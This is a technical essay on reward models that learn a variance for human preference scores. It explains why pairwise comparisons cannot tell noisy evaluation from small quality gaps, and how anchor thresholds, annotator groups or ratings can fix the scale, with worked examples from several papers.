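Suppose the network predicts a mean score of 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the first response's predicted win rate is Φ(1/√2), or 76%.

Training then calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each output and moves the output in the direction that lowers the loss. The table shows the loss for each possible label and how far each output would move per unit of step size if training could adjust the outputs directly.

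| | First response wins | Second response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.274 | 1.428 |
| Change in first mean | +0.289 | −0.916 |
| Change in second mean | −0.289 | +0.916 |
| Change in each standard deviation | −0.145 | +0.458 |

With a step size of 0.1, a win for the first response raises its predicted win rate from 76% to about 78%, and a loss lowers it to 71%.

A smaller standard deviation makes the prediction more confident, which reduces the loss when the label agrees with the order of the means and increases it when the label contradicts that order. A contradicting label changes the loss 3.2 times as much as an agreeing one because the model gave it a probability of only 24%, compared with 76% for the agreeing label (76/24 ≈ 3.2). The two effects therefore balance when 76% of labels agree, since 76 changes of −0.145 and 24 changes of +0.458 add up to about zero.

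Suppose the network starts from these values in both the easy and the hard domain of the last section. The standard deviations rise by an average of 0.07 per label in the hard domain, where 64% of labels favour the better response, and fall by about 0.10 in the easy domain, where 92% do. A correction for evaluation difficulty would need to behave this way.

But the means in the hard domain move closer together at the same time, which also lowers the predicted win rate. Each mean initially moves twice as far as each standard deviation. Training stops once the prediction reaches 64%. By then, some of the domain's noise has increased the standard deviations, and some has shrunk the score gap, as it would in a fixed-noise model. The split depends on the starting values, the learning rate and whatever else the network has to fit.

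The slope with respect to s1 is proportional to

(m1 − m2) · s1 / (s1² + s2²)^(3/2).

When the network predicts equal means for two responses, the gradient with respect to their standard deviations is zero, whichever response wins. In a domain so noisy that the network has learned no difference between the responses, the standard deviations therefore get almost no training signal.

The formula also means that surprising results mostly increase the standard deviation of whichever response already has the larger one. In the earlier example, A and B have standard deviations of 0.3 and 3, so the slope with respect to B's standard deviation is ten times as steep as the slope for A's. If the network outputs the logarithm of s, as most do, the ratio is 100 to 1. If the network attributes noise to the wrong kind of response, it can correct the mistake only through other comparisons in which the two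 kinds are compared against different alternatives.

### Hard and soft labels

A moderate standard deviation can only come from a mixture of hard labels, some that agree with the order of the means and some that contradict it. If a label agrees, the loss keeps falling as the standard deviations shrink to zero. If it contradicts the order, the loss keeps falling as they grow, and approaches 0.69, the loss for a prediction of 50%.

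When each pair has only one label, the network has to infer that mixture from similar pairs, as it does the size of a score gap. If it memorises the winner of each training pair, its mean scores agree with every training label, and it can reduce the loss further by shrinking the standard deviations.

A soft label records how evaluators split on a single pair. If a share w of them chose the first response, the loss is w times the loss for a win plus (1 − w) times the loss for a defeat. This loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals w, so a single pair can set a finite target for the ratio of the mean gap to the noise.

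Taking a majority vote can make training lower the standard deviations when the individual votes would raise them. Suppose two of three evaluators choose the first response in the worked example. A soft label of two-thirds raises each standard deviation by 0.056 per unit of step size, because 67% agreement is less than the predicted 76%. Three separate hard labels have the same average effect. But a majority vote records only a win for the first response, which lowers each standard deviation by 0.145 per unit of step size.

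When Zhang and colleagues replaced majority labels with individual ones, they also had the model output a distribution, so that it could learn how much evaluations vary between users.

A soft label based on a few votes is still a rough measurement. If each evaluator independently has a 76% chance of choosing the first response, three evaluators will be unanimous 45% of the time. Soft labels therefore reduce but don't eliminate the need to pool similar pairs.

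### Categories instead of a bell curve

A normal distribution describes evaluations that cluster around one value. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume this distribution for a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Such splits are common in preference data, as when some users want a long answer and others a short one.

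In the categorical form of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues choose a fixed set of evenly spaced score levels, and the network outputs a probability for each level. To predict how likely the first response is to be preferred over the second, the model adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which the first response has the higher level, plus half the probability of a tie. When the first response is preferred, the loss is the negative logarithm of that total.

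For example, if there are three levels with values 0, 1 and 2, a bland response might be certain to be at level 1. A divisive response might have a 40% chance of being at level 0 and a 60% chance of being at level 2, so it beats the bland one 60% of the time. The divisive response has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.96.

The loss uses only the order of the levels. If the top level had a value of 10 instead of 2, every predicted win rate would stay the same, but the divisive response's mean would rise to 6 and its variance to 24. The categorical form allows more varied distribution shapes, but its means and variances depend on the spacing its designers chose.

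Siththaranjan and colleagues also measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. They divide the variance of the mean scores across responses by the sum of that variance and the average learned variance. If the mean scores have a variance of 3 and the average learned variance is 1, the result is 0.75, so the text of the responses accounts for three-quarters of the variation in their evaluations. But the offset problem returns when the responses answer different prompts. Moving the prompts' offsets further apart increases the variance of the means without changing any predicted comparison, so the measure can rise even though evaluators agree no more.

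### Adding noise to Bradley-Terry

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to uncertain scores. Each response's score has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The predicted rate at which response 1 beats response 2 is the average of sigmoid(z), where z is a random draw from response 1's distribution minus a random draw from response 2's. This difference is also normal, with mean m1 − m2 and standard deviation √(s1² + s2²).

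This average has no simple formula, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw random numbers e from a standard normal distribution, calculate

z = (m1 − m2) + e · √(s1² + s2²)

for each one, and average the sigmoids. In the worked example, draws of −1, 0 and 1 give z values of −0.41, 1 and 2.41. Their sigmoids are 0.40, 0.73 and 0.92, and the average is 0.68. Writing z in this way keeps the randomness in e, so training can still calculate how the result would change with m and s. With few draws, taking the logarithm of the average tends to overstate the loss slightly, especially when s is large, which adds a small pressure towards low standard deviations.

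The exact prediction in this example is also about 68%, compared with 76% under the mean-and-variance loss for the same outputs. Bradley-Terry already includes noise with a fixed variance of about 3.3, and the learned variances add to it. If both standard deviations fall to zero, the prediction is the ordinary Bradley-Terry 73%, whereas the mean-and-variance model would give the first response a 100% chance of winning. A standard deviation of 1 therefore means something different in the two models.

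Sun, Cheng and colleagues use the shape of the sigmoid to explain whether training widens or shrinks the spread of z. Above zero the curve flattens, so spreading z around a positive value lowers the sigmoid's average, and training shrinks the spread when the label agrees with the means. Below zero the curve bends the other way, so training widens the spread when the label contradicts the means. They describe these cases as correct and wrong predictions, but a label can contradict the means because either the labeler or the network made a mistake, and the spread grows in both cases.

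They don't treat s as the final measure of uncertainty. They argue that a response with a wide distribution may still be clearly better or worse than others if its mean is far from theirs. Their measure is how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

√(2·s1·s2 / (s1² + s2²)) · exp(−(m1 − m2)² / (4(s1² + s2²))).

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. In the worked example it is 0.88.

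This measure can fail when the other responses answer different prompts. A prompt's arbitrary offset could shift the distributions of its responses so far from the others that they barely overlap. Those responses would then appear highly certain, however much evaluators disagreed about them. Using s alone avoids this problem because offsets don't affect it.

### Learning the spread from ratings

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, learn the distribution from ratings of single responses. They use HelpSteer2, in which each response has separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every attribute, and training maximises the probability of the recorded ratings. For one attribute with rating R, the loss is, up to a constant,

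log s + (R − m)² / (2s²).

The first term penalises a large standard deviation, and the second penalises ratings that fall far from the mean relative to s. With m = 3 and s = 1, a rating of 3 lowers s and a rating of 5 raises it three times as strongly. The two terms balance when s² equals the average squared distance between the ratings and the mean. Unlike a comparison, a rating gives a distance from the prediction in the units of the rating scale. But the training data has only one value per attribute for each response, so the network still has to infer the spread from responses it treats as similar.

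Lou and colleagues also tried a version that has the same two outputs, a mean m and a standard deviation s, but doesn't learn the spread of evaluations. It draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimises the squared distance between that score and the rating R. On average, this loss equals (m − R)² + s². Because a larger s always increases the loss, training pushes s towards zero on every response. In their experiments it fell to around 0.01. They therefore used the maximum-likelihood version for their work on uncertainty, although the other version was slightly better at picking the preferred response.

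The model's single score is a weighted sum of the attributes, but its uncertainty is the unweighted sum of their variances, which is not the variance of the score. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and a variance of 1, and verbosity has a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 4. The unweighted sum is 5, mostly because of verbosity. If the attributes are independent, as the model assumes, the variance of the score is only 0.68, and nearly all of it comes from helpfulness.

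### Ensembles and Bayesian models

Other preference models also report an uncertainty for each score, but it usually means something different. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, classes the three proposals above as mean-variance estimation. These methods capture aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the data itself, such as evaluation noise. The ensembles and Bayesian methods that *RewardUQ* tests are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model having limited data. The paper's fourth group has no separate uncertainty output and treats a small score gap as a sign of uncertainty about which response people prefer.

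An ensemble is a set of preference models that differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes in their training data. To save computing power, developers often have the members share one language model and train only a small final network for each. The ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation of those scores.

Suppose an ensemble is trained on 10,000 comparisons from the hard domain, where 64% of evaluators choose the better response. Every member can estimate that rate accurately, so their score gaps should all be close to 0.57 and the ensemble's uncertainty should be small, even though evaluators still disagree. With only ten comparisons from the easy domain, the members' score gaps may differ widely even if all ten labels agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that more data would not necessarily shrink their own method's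 distributions to a single value, because those distributions describe variation caused by hidden context.

The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* shows the difference even more clearly. It calculates the score as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the response, and it estimates how precisely the training data determines the weights. Suppose there is only one feature, it differs by 1 between the two responses in every comparison, and the starting assumption about its weight counts as much as one comparison. For a response whose feature equals 1, the uncertainty is 0.1 after 99 comparisons and 0.01 after 9,999. The uncertainty doesn't depend on which responses won, because the formula uses only the features of the compared responses.

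That version leaves out some weights to save computation. The full formula weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted win rate. This weight is about 0.07 in the easy domain and 0.23 in the hard one. With equal numbers of comparisons, the hard domain would therefore have the lower uncertainty, the opposite of what a learned variance should show. This happens because a win rate near 50% determines a score gap more precisely than a lopsided one does.

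Free offsets also make an ensemble's uncertainty misleading. If two members give a prompt different offsets, the standard deviation of their scores looks like ignorance even when they predict identical win rates. *RewardUQ* counters this with a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Lou and colleagues combine the two approaches by training three of their two-output models with different random seeds. The largest gap between the models' scores is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. They use the largest spread that any one model predicts to cover both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so a high value could mean that people disagree about such responses or that the models have seen too few of them.

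## Can comparisons tell a noisy domain from one whose responses are close in quality?

When the better response wins only 64% of comparisons, evaluators may be judging a large difference in quality unreliably or a small one reliably. A learned variance can correct for hard domains only if training can separate these two cases. Comparisons alone can't separate them, because evaluators compare responses to the same prompt, and any set of such comparisons fits both explanations equally well.

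### Rescaling one prompt at a time

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han, Zhang and Zhou prove that comparisons leave two choices open in a mean-and-variance model. Adding the same constant to every mean changes no predicted preference, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive factor. The constant cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. A factor c cancels because it multiplies both the gap and the noise:

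(c·m1 − c·m2) / √(c²·s1² + c²·s2²) = (m1 − m2) / √(s1² + s2²).

Their proposition uses one constant and one factor for the whole dataset. When evaluators compare only responses to the same prompt, both can differ between prompts. Take any function b(x) of the prompt and any positive function c(x), and replace

m(x, y) with c(x)·m(x, y) + b(x), and s(x, y) with c(x)·s(x, y).

The two responses in a comparison share the prompt x, so b(x) and c(x) cancel just as the single constant and factor did. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) states the same result about the factor for a Bradley-Terry model in which all responses to a prompt share one noise level. An ordinary preference model already has the free offset b(x), and learning a variance adds a second free choice, the factor c(x).

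The earlier example of an easy and a hard domain shows what this means for a correction. The hard domain has two possible explanations:

| | Easy domain | Hard domain, if noisy | Hard domain, if responses are close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Win rate of the better response | 92% | 64% | 64% |
| Correction needed to a fixed-noise model's gap | None | × 4 | None |

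Multiplying the last column's gap and noise by 4 gives the column before it. If a developer assumes that the domain is noisy when its responses are actually close in quality, the policy will respond to small differences as if they were four times as large. With β = 1 and quality as the score, training should multiply the odds of the better response by 1.28, but the mistaken correction multiplies them by 2.72.

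Soft labels measure each win rate more precisely, but they don't help distinguish a noisy domain from one whose responses are close in quality. Both explanations predict the same win rate and, if evaluators judge independently, the same share of unanimous votes.

Rankings don't help either. Suppose an evaluator ranks responses by perceived quality. Multiplying all the perceived qualities by 4 and adding a constant doesn't change their order, so the evaluator makes the same pairwise choices and produces the same full ranking. This holds even if the errors aren't normal or independent. It also applies to the categorical form of distributional preference learning, where the spacing of the score levels could differ between prompts without affecting any prediction.

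Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the two cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A difference is hidden when it is large but costly to notice, as when a fluent response is subtly misleading. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring one response are

default + attention × quality gap,

where the default covers influences such as a liking for a familiar format. If the default is zero, a gap of 0.5 with an attention of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 5 with an attention of 0.1. Xing proves that comparisons cannot separate the two factors, whichever model a developer fits to them. A prior belief about attention would select one answer, but the labels could not confirm it.

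Low attention also makes it harder to learn which response is better. Xing shows that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1 / (attention × gap)², so cutting attention to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many labels. With enough labels, one could identify the better response, but not how much better it is.

### What more responses per prompt can reveal

Comparisons can sometimes show that one response is noisier than another to the same prompt. Thurstone gave an example with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. B and C are equally good on average and both are better than A, but C is difficult to evaluate. Judges split evenly between B and C, but perhaps 90% or 95% of them prefer B to A, while only 70% or 80% prefer C to A. The even split implies that B and C have the same average quality, so C's lower win rate against A must come from noise. If the judges had compared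 only A and C, the same result could have meant that C was easy to evaluate but only slightly better than A.

Usually no pair splits evenly, so one has to solve for all the means and standard deviations together. Comparing every pair among k responses to a prompt gives k(k − 1)/2 win rates. Thurstone counts 2k − 2 unknowns, because the offset and scale factor are arbitrary and one mean can be set to 0 and one standard deviation to 1.

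| Responses to the prompt | Win rates | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 36 | 16 |

Comparisons between only two responses can't determine even their relative noise. Suppose the better one wins 64% of the time, and set the worse one's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The better one could have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 3.

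Comparing three responses narrows the possible means and standard deviations but doesn't determine them. The earlier responses A, B and C had means of 1, 1.2 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3, 3 and 0.3. All three win rates would be the same if C stayed the same but A had a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and B had a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 4.76. So we can't tell from the comparisons whether A is as easy to judge as C or has twice the noise.

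Four responses are the first case in which the counts match, but matching counts don't guarantee a usable answer. These two sets of values predict almost the same six win rates:

| Response | Mean, equal noise | Standard deviation | Mean, rising noise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2.61 | 1.55 |
| Best | 3 | 1 | 4.26 | 1.74 |

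The predictions differ by less than 0.05 percentage points, and even a million comparisons of each pair would not reliably distinguish them. Adding a fifth response doesn't resolve this. If the response has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 under equal noise, then a model with rising noise can fit the comparisons almost as well by giving it a mean of 6.08 and a standard deviation of 1.90.

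The near-tie occurs because a change in the means can almost cancel a change in the variances. Start with every variance equal to 1 and add a small amount ε·m to each, so that better responses become slightly noisier. For two responses with means m1 and m2, the standard deviation of the difference grows by a factor of about 1 + ε(m1 + m2)/4. Now add ε·m²/4 to each mean. The gap becomes

(m1 − m2) · (1 + ε(m1 + m2)/4),

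so it grows by the same factor and the predicted win rate barely changes. This works for every pair at once, however many responses there are. It may partly explain why Fang and colleagues found that a model trained on HelpSteer2 comparisons learned means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated. Comparisons give a network little reason to avoid such a link.

The table of counts also assumes that the win rates are known and the errors are uncorrelated. InstructGPT's contractors ranked enough responses per prompt for the counts to match, but one contractor's ranking gives only one winner for each pair, not a win rate. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that when errors can be correlated, pairwise comparisons are not enough to recover the means and the pattern of noise, but best-of-three choices are. Even these choices don't determine the absolute size of the noise,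 because multiplying every perceived quality by the same positive factor leaves each choice unchanged.

Thurstone accepted that measurements would be relative, and in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* he made the dispersion of one item the natural unit for the whole scale. This works for one set of specimens that judges compare with each other. If a preference model used such a unit separately for each prompt, the hard domain's gap would be 1/2 = 0.5 and the easy domain's would be 1/0.5 = 2. This is the same fourfold mismatch that the learned variance was meant to remove.

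Xing explains why comparisons can reveal differences in noise within a prompt but not the noise that all its responses share. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of B beating A plus the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of B beating C. For the responses A, B and C above, the first two add up to 4.78, but the third is only 0.64. Xing proves that a single set of scores can fit all the log-odds only if such sums agree around every loop of comparisons. Votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, break this rule by more than chance would explain. A domain correction needs to measure shared noise, such as equally low attention to every pair, but such noise shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor, so the sums still agree.

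### Fixed logistic noise as an apparent exception

The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model seems to avoid the free factor. Sun, Cheng and colleagues add learned normal noise to Bradley-Terry's logistic noise, which has a fixed size. If two responses have mean rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that the first wins 68% of the time. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by 4 raises the prediction to 75%, because the logistic noise stays the same size. The loss therefore differs between the two sets of values.

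But the scale depends on assuming that the logistic noise represents the same amount of quality in every domain. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all the noise as fixed, which is a stronger version of this assumption. Fang and colleagues note that this is why the only freedom left in its scores is an additive constant. If the logistic part of evaluators' noise were really four times as large in fiction as in arithmetic, a quality gap of 1 in fiction would look the same as a gap of 0.25 with a quarter of the noise. Fitting the model would give the second description, because the size of the logistic part is fixed.

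Even under the assumption, a single pair gives one win rate for two unknowns, the gap and the combined learned variance. A win rate of 64% fits all of these:

| Gap between means | Learned standard deviation of each response |
|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.8 |

The first row is the ordinary Bradley-Terry solution. The learned part can only add noise to the fixed part, so the model also can't represent a domain with less noise than the logistic minimum. In such a domain, the model fits evaluators' greater consistency with larger score gaps, as a fixed-noise model would.

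Comparing more responses to the same prompt could in principle separate the gap in quality from the variance, but only through the exact shape of the logistic curve. Normal noise with a variance of about 2.9 closely approximates the logistic noise. With that substitution, each response would have a total variance of s² + 1.45, and multiplying the means by c and the total variances by c² would again leave every prediction unchanged. The data can therefore fix the scale only through the small differences between the two curves, and nobody has reason to think that evaluators' errors follow either curve that precisely.

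### How the network chooses

A trained network still outputs specific means and standard deviations, even where the comparisons don't determine them. The outputs then depend on the network's starting values, its regularisation and the features it shares between prompts.

The influence of the starting values can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose training directly adjusts two means and the logarithms of two standard deviations in very small steps. Let a1 and a2 be the slopes of the loss with respect to the means, and d1 and d2 the slopes with respect to the logarithms. Rescaling changes each mean in proportion to its size and both logarithms by the same amount. Since rescaling doesn't affect the loss,

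m1·a1 + m2·a2 + d1 + d2 = 0.

Each output moves in proportion to its own slope, so this equation implies that

(m1² + m2²)/2 + log s1 + log s2

keeps its starting value throughout training. The starting point and the win rate together determine where training ends.

In the table, both domains start with means of 1 and 0, as in the earlier worked example, and only the initial standard deviation varies. Each result reproduces the win rates of 92% and 64%.

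| Initial standard deviation | Easy domain: gap, standard deviation | Hard domain: gap, standard deviation | Easy gap ÷ hard gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.225, 0.113 | 0.057, 0.113 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.63, 0.81 | 0.55, 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.78, 1.89 | 2.54, 5.07 | 1.5 |
| True values | 1, 0.5 | 1, 2 | 1 |

Starting at 0.1, the model learns the same standard deviation in both domains and keeps the full fourfold mismatch between their score gaps. Starting at 10, it removes most of the mismatch. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so no test of how well the model predicts them could show which result is closer to the truth. A real network adjusts shared weights rather than individual outputs, so its results will differ from these figures, but its loss doesn't depend on the scale either.

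Regularisation can favour one scale over another. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, also pulls its outputs towards default values. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, the network outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation, so an output of zero means a standard deviation of 1. Their language-model version passes the output through the softplus function to obtain the variance, so an output of zero gives a variance of 0.69, or a standard deviation of 0.83. Pulling every domain towards the same standard deviation favours the fixed-noise explanation, in which hard domains have smaller quality gaps.

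Khorasani and colleagues make these choices explicit. Their method trains a policy on comparisons. It subtracts a margin from each score gap, based on how strongly annotators preferred the winner, and divides the result by a learned scale for the prompt. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, and they prove that one comparison cannot identify a prompt's scale, so they fit a single network to all the prompts, using features such as the prompt's domain. The network's scales must lie between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1, and a penalty on the squared logarithm of each scale pulls it towards 1. One prompt's scale can therefore never be more than four times another's, whatever the labels. They don't assume that the learned scales equal evaluation noise, because the scales may also reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to fit them.

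### Learning the scale from other prompts

One reply is that a network cannot set c(x) separately for every prompt, because it shares weights across prompts. What it learns about quality in an easy domain might therefore help it estimate noise in a hard one.

Suppose two responses differ mainly in that one contains a factual error, and the response without the error wins 92% of the time in the easy domain and 64% in the hard one. If the error lowers quality by the same amount in both domains, the hard domain must have four times the noise. A network built so that an error lowers the quality score by the same amount in every domain could learn this ratio from comparisons alone.

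This conclusion depends on errors mattering equally in both domains, but an error in a short story may matter less than one in legal advice. If it matters a quarter as much and the noise is the same, the win rates are still 92% and 64%. A language model reads the prompt along with the response, so it can represent either explanation, more noise or smaller differences in quality. A preference for smooth functions doesn't settle the question either, because arithmetic and fiction prompts are different enough for c(x) to change gradually between them.

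The reply is more persuasive when several features show the same pattern. If accuracy, clarity and tone all have a quarter of their usual effect on evaluators' choices in the hard domain, a single increase in noise explains all three. A network biased towards simple explanations might learn this one. But the same pattern could appear without extra noise in casual conversation, where an inaccurate, unclear or rude answer may do less harm than it would in medical advice. If the effects shrink by different amounts, noise alone cannot explain them, and the network has to determine how much of each reduction comes from quality and how much from noise.

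Generalisation can work when something other than the prompt determines the noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets the noise scale depend on the annotator's background, while quality depends only on the prompt and response. If one group of annotators prefers the better response 92% of the time and another does so 64% of the time on the same pairs, the second group's noise is about four times as large under the normal model. The quality gap cannot explain the difference, because both groups judged the same responses.

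Even this model needs a convention to fix its overall scale, because doubling every annotator's scale and halving every quality gap would otherwise leave its predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues fix the scale by including a known term in the function that predicts each annotator's scale. Their proof that training finds the right values also assumes that training starts close to them.

Researchers can give the same pair of responses to two groups of annotators, but they can't move a pair to another domain without changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues treat annotators' characteristics as independent of the prompts and responses, whereas a new prompt can change both the responses' quality and how reliably people judge them. Learning a variance that separates these two effects therefore requires information from outside the comparisons, such as anchor labels, which record whether a single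 response passes a fixed quality threshold.

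## What extra information would fix the scale?

Fixing the scale requires a reference point that stays the same across prompts. It could be a standard that evaluators apply to single responses, a direct comparison between responses to different prompts, a group of evaluators whose reliability developers already know, or a correct answer. Each depends on an assumption that comparisons within a prompt cannot test.

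### Two thresholds

Fang and colleagues proved that comparisons alone do not determine the scale, and they fix it with anchor labels. An evaluator looks at one response and records whether its quality passes a low threshold, t1 (perhaps "acceptable"), and whether it passes a higher one, t2 (perhaps "excellent"). If evaluations of the response are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the response passes a threshold t with probability Φ((m − t)/s).

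Let q1 and q2 be the two pass rates, and let z1 and z2 be the values for which Φ(z1) = q1 and Φ(z2) = q2. Then

m − t1 = s·z1 and m − t2 = s·z2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

s = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2) and m = t1 + s·z1.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The z values are 1.28 and −0.52, so the standard deviation s is 2/1.81, or about 1.11, and the mean m is −1 + 1.11 × 1.28, or about 0.42.

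One threshold would not be enough to fix the scale. A 90% chance of passing −1 fits a mean of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 1, but it also fits a mean of 4.13 with a standard deviation of 4. Adding comparisons doesn't help, because stretching every response's distribution away from −1 by the same factor changes no win rate and no pass rate at −1. The second threshold fixes the scale because this stretching changes the pass rates at 1.

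Two thresholds can therefore distinguish between the last section's two explanations of the hard domain. In this table, the means of the two responses are equally far above and below zero.

| | Noisy judgments | Responses close in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 1 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 2 | 0.5 |
| Win rate of the better response | 64% | 64% |
| Better response passes −1 | 77% | 99% |
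| Better response passes 1 | 40% | 4% |

For training, the two labels put each response into one of three classes: below both thresholds, between them or above both. With the mean and standard deviation from the first example, a model gives these classes probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. The anchor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded class, so it is 2.30, 0.51 or 1.20 respectively. Fang and colleagues multiply this loss by a weight λ, add it to the usual loss on comparisons with soft labels, and minimise the sum. They set λ to 0.1 in their language-model experiments. The responses with anchor labels can differ from the ones that evaluators compared.

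Fang and colleagues also prove that the errors in the estimated means and standard deviations shrink towards zero as both datasets grow. The smaller dataset limits how fast they shrink, so a million comparisons cannot make up for a shortage of anchor labels. If the model's flexibility grows at the right rate, the errors shrink as fast as any method can guarantee for estimating an unknown smooth function. The proof assumes that the true means and standard deviations vary smoothly with the features the network extracts, that both datasets cover the same kinds of responses, and that the anchor labels follow the normal model. Under these assumptions, the anchor labels alone determine the scale, so any distortion in them also distorts the scale.

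The precision of the estimates depends on where the thresholds are. Two thresholds that almost coincide provide nearly the same information, and a very low or very high threshold provides little because almost every response passes or fails it. If sampling error lowers q2 in the first example from 0.30 to 0.27, the estimated standard deviation falls only from 1.11 to 1.06. With thresholds at 0 and 0.2, the same error of three percentage points in the second pass rate would lower it from 1.11 to 0.78.

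### When thresholds differ between domains

The two equations treat t1 and t2 as the same levels of quality in every domain. Evaluators may break this assumption in two ways, with very different consequences.

Raters may hold one domain to a higher standard than another. If both thresholds are 0.5 higher for legal advice than for arithmetic, the equations return means that are 0.5 too low for legal advice, but the standard deviations and the gaps between responses are still correct. Policy training and best-of-n sampling are unaffected, because every legal advice score shifts by the same amount. A rule that blocks responses below a fixed score would be too strict on legal advice.

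The distance between the thresholds may also differ across domains. Suppose the step from "acceptable" to "excellent" covers four times as much quality in fiction as in arithmetic, but the equations use a distance of 2 for both. Every quality gap and standard deviation in fiction is then estimated at a quarter of its true size. A gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 appears as 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the responses seem similar in quality when the judgments are actually noisy. A correction for evaluation difficulty therefore depends mainly on the distance between the thresholds.

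Fang and colleagues use AI systems in place of the evaluator in their experiments. One set of anchors comes from a small version of Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing preference model. Two others come from DeepSeek language models, which rate each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Instruction following and factual correctness each make up 25% of the total, completeness 20%, and clarity, conciseness and safety 10% each. Fang and colleagues subtract the average score for the whole training set and use the 25th and 75th percentiles as thresholds for every prompt.

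Skywork-Reward-V2 is also a Bradley-Terry model, so its scores have arbitrary offsets and smaller gaps in noisy domains. If it shrinks the hard domain's gaps to a quarter of their proper size, a given score difference there represents four times as large a difference in quality. A new model anchored to these scores would then learn the same mismatch that the learned variance should correct.

When an AI judge uses a written rubric, the offsets in its scores are less arbitrary, but it can still shrink the gaps between good and bad responses. A judge that can't tell a sound contract from a flawed one may give both a middling score. The rubric also gives factual correctness the same weight in a short story as in medical advice.

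These anchors also differ from those in the theory, which treats an anchor label as a random draw from the evaluations a response might receive. A preference model gives a response the same score every time, and Fang and colleagues ran the DeepSeek judges at a setting that makes their output nearly deterministic, so the true pass rate of each response is close to 0 or 1. A network that predicted the AI scores perfectly would learn standard deviations near zero from the anchors, however much people disagreed, because human disagreement enters only through the comparisons. Any larger standard deviation that the anchors support reflects the network's failure to predict the AI scores.

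Fang and colleagues tested wrong anchor labels in a simulation, where they drew the labels from the true distribution of evaluations. The anchored model still did better than the same model without anchors when up to 40% of the labels were moved to another class at random. But these errors were equally likely for every kind of prompt. A scorer that consistently misjudges one domain would distort that domain's scale, and more labels from the same scorer would not reduce the distortion.

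### Quality labels and ratings

Labelling responses "good", "normal" or "bad" gives the same information as two anchor labels, since both sort responses into three classes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels without assuming a Gaussian distribution. Its preference model is a language model that rates a response from 1 to 9, and the probabilities it gives to the nine digits form the distribution of the score. Bad responses should score 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9.

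When a response labelled good beats one labelled bad, the target is a rating of 7 to 9 for the first and 1 to 3 for the second. Training on that target alone would not favor a 9 over a 7. Chen and colleagues therefore widen the target to include other combinations in which the winner has the higher rating, which trains the model to move the two ratings further apart. This improves its rankings, but the spread of a rating then depends on the wider target as well as on disagreement between evaluators.

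The numbers assigned to the classes are still a convention. When Chen and colleagues changed the scale to 0 to 9, with only 4 and 5 counting as normal, average accuracy on four benchmarks changed by 0.1 percentage points. Ranking accuracy is therefore little help in deciding where the boundaries belong.

The labels also come from different sources in different domains. For general prompts, GPT-4o rated several qualities of each response, and Chen and colleagues converted the average into a class. In mathematics and coding, they checked responses against known solutions and changed the label of any wrong answer to "bad", but they had no such check for more subjective tasks. For role-play, six human experts chose the labels, and at least two had to agree. The model's instructions define quality for general prompts as being helpful, truthful and harmless, but for role-play as being relevant,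 credible and interesting. "Good" means the same level of quality in both only if the people who set the two standards made them equally demanding.

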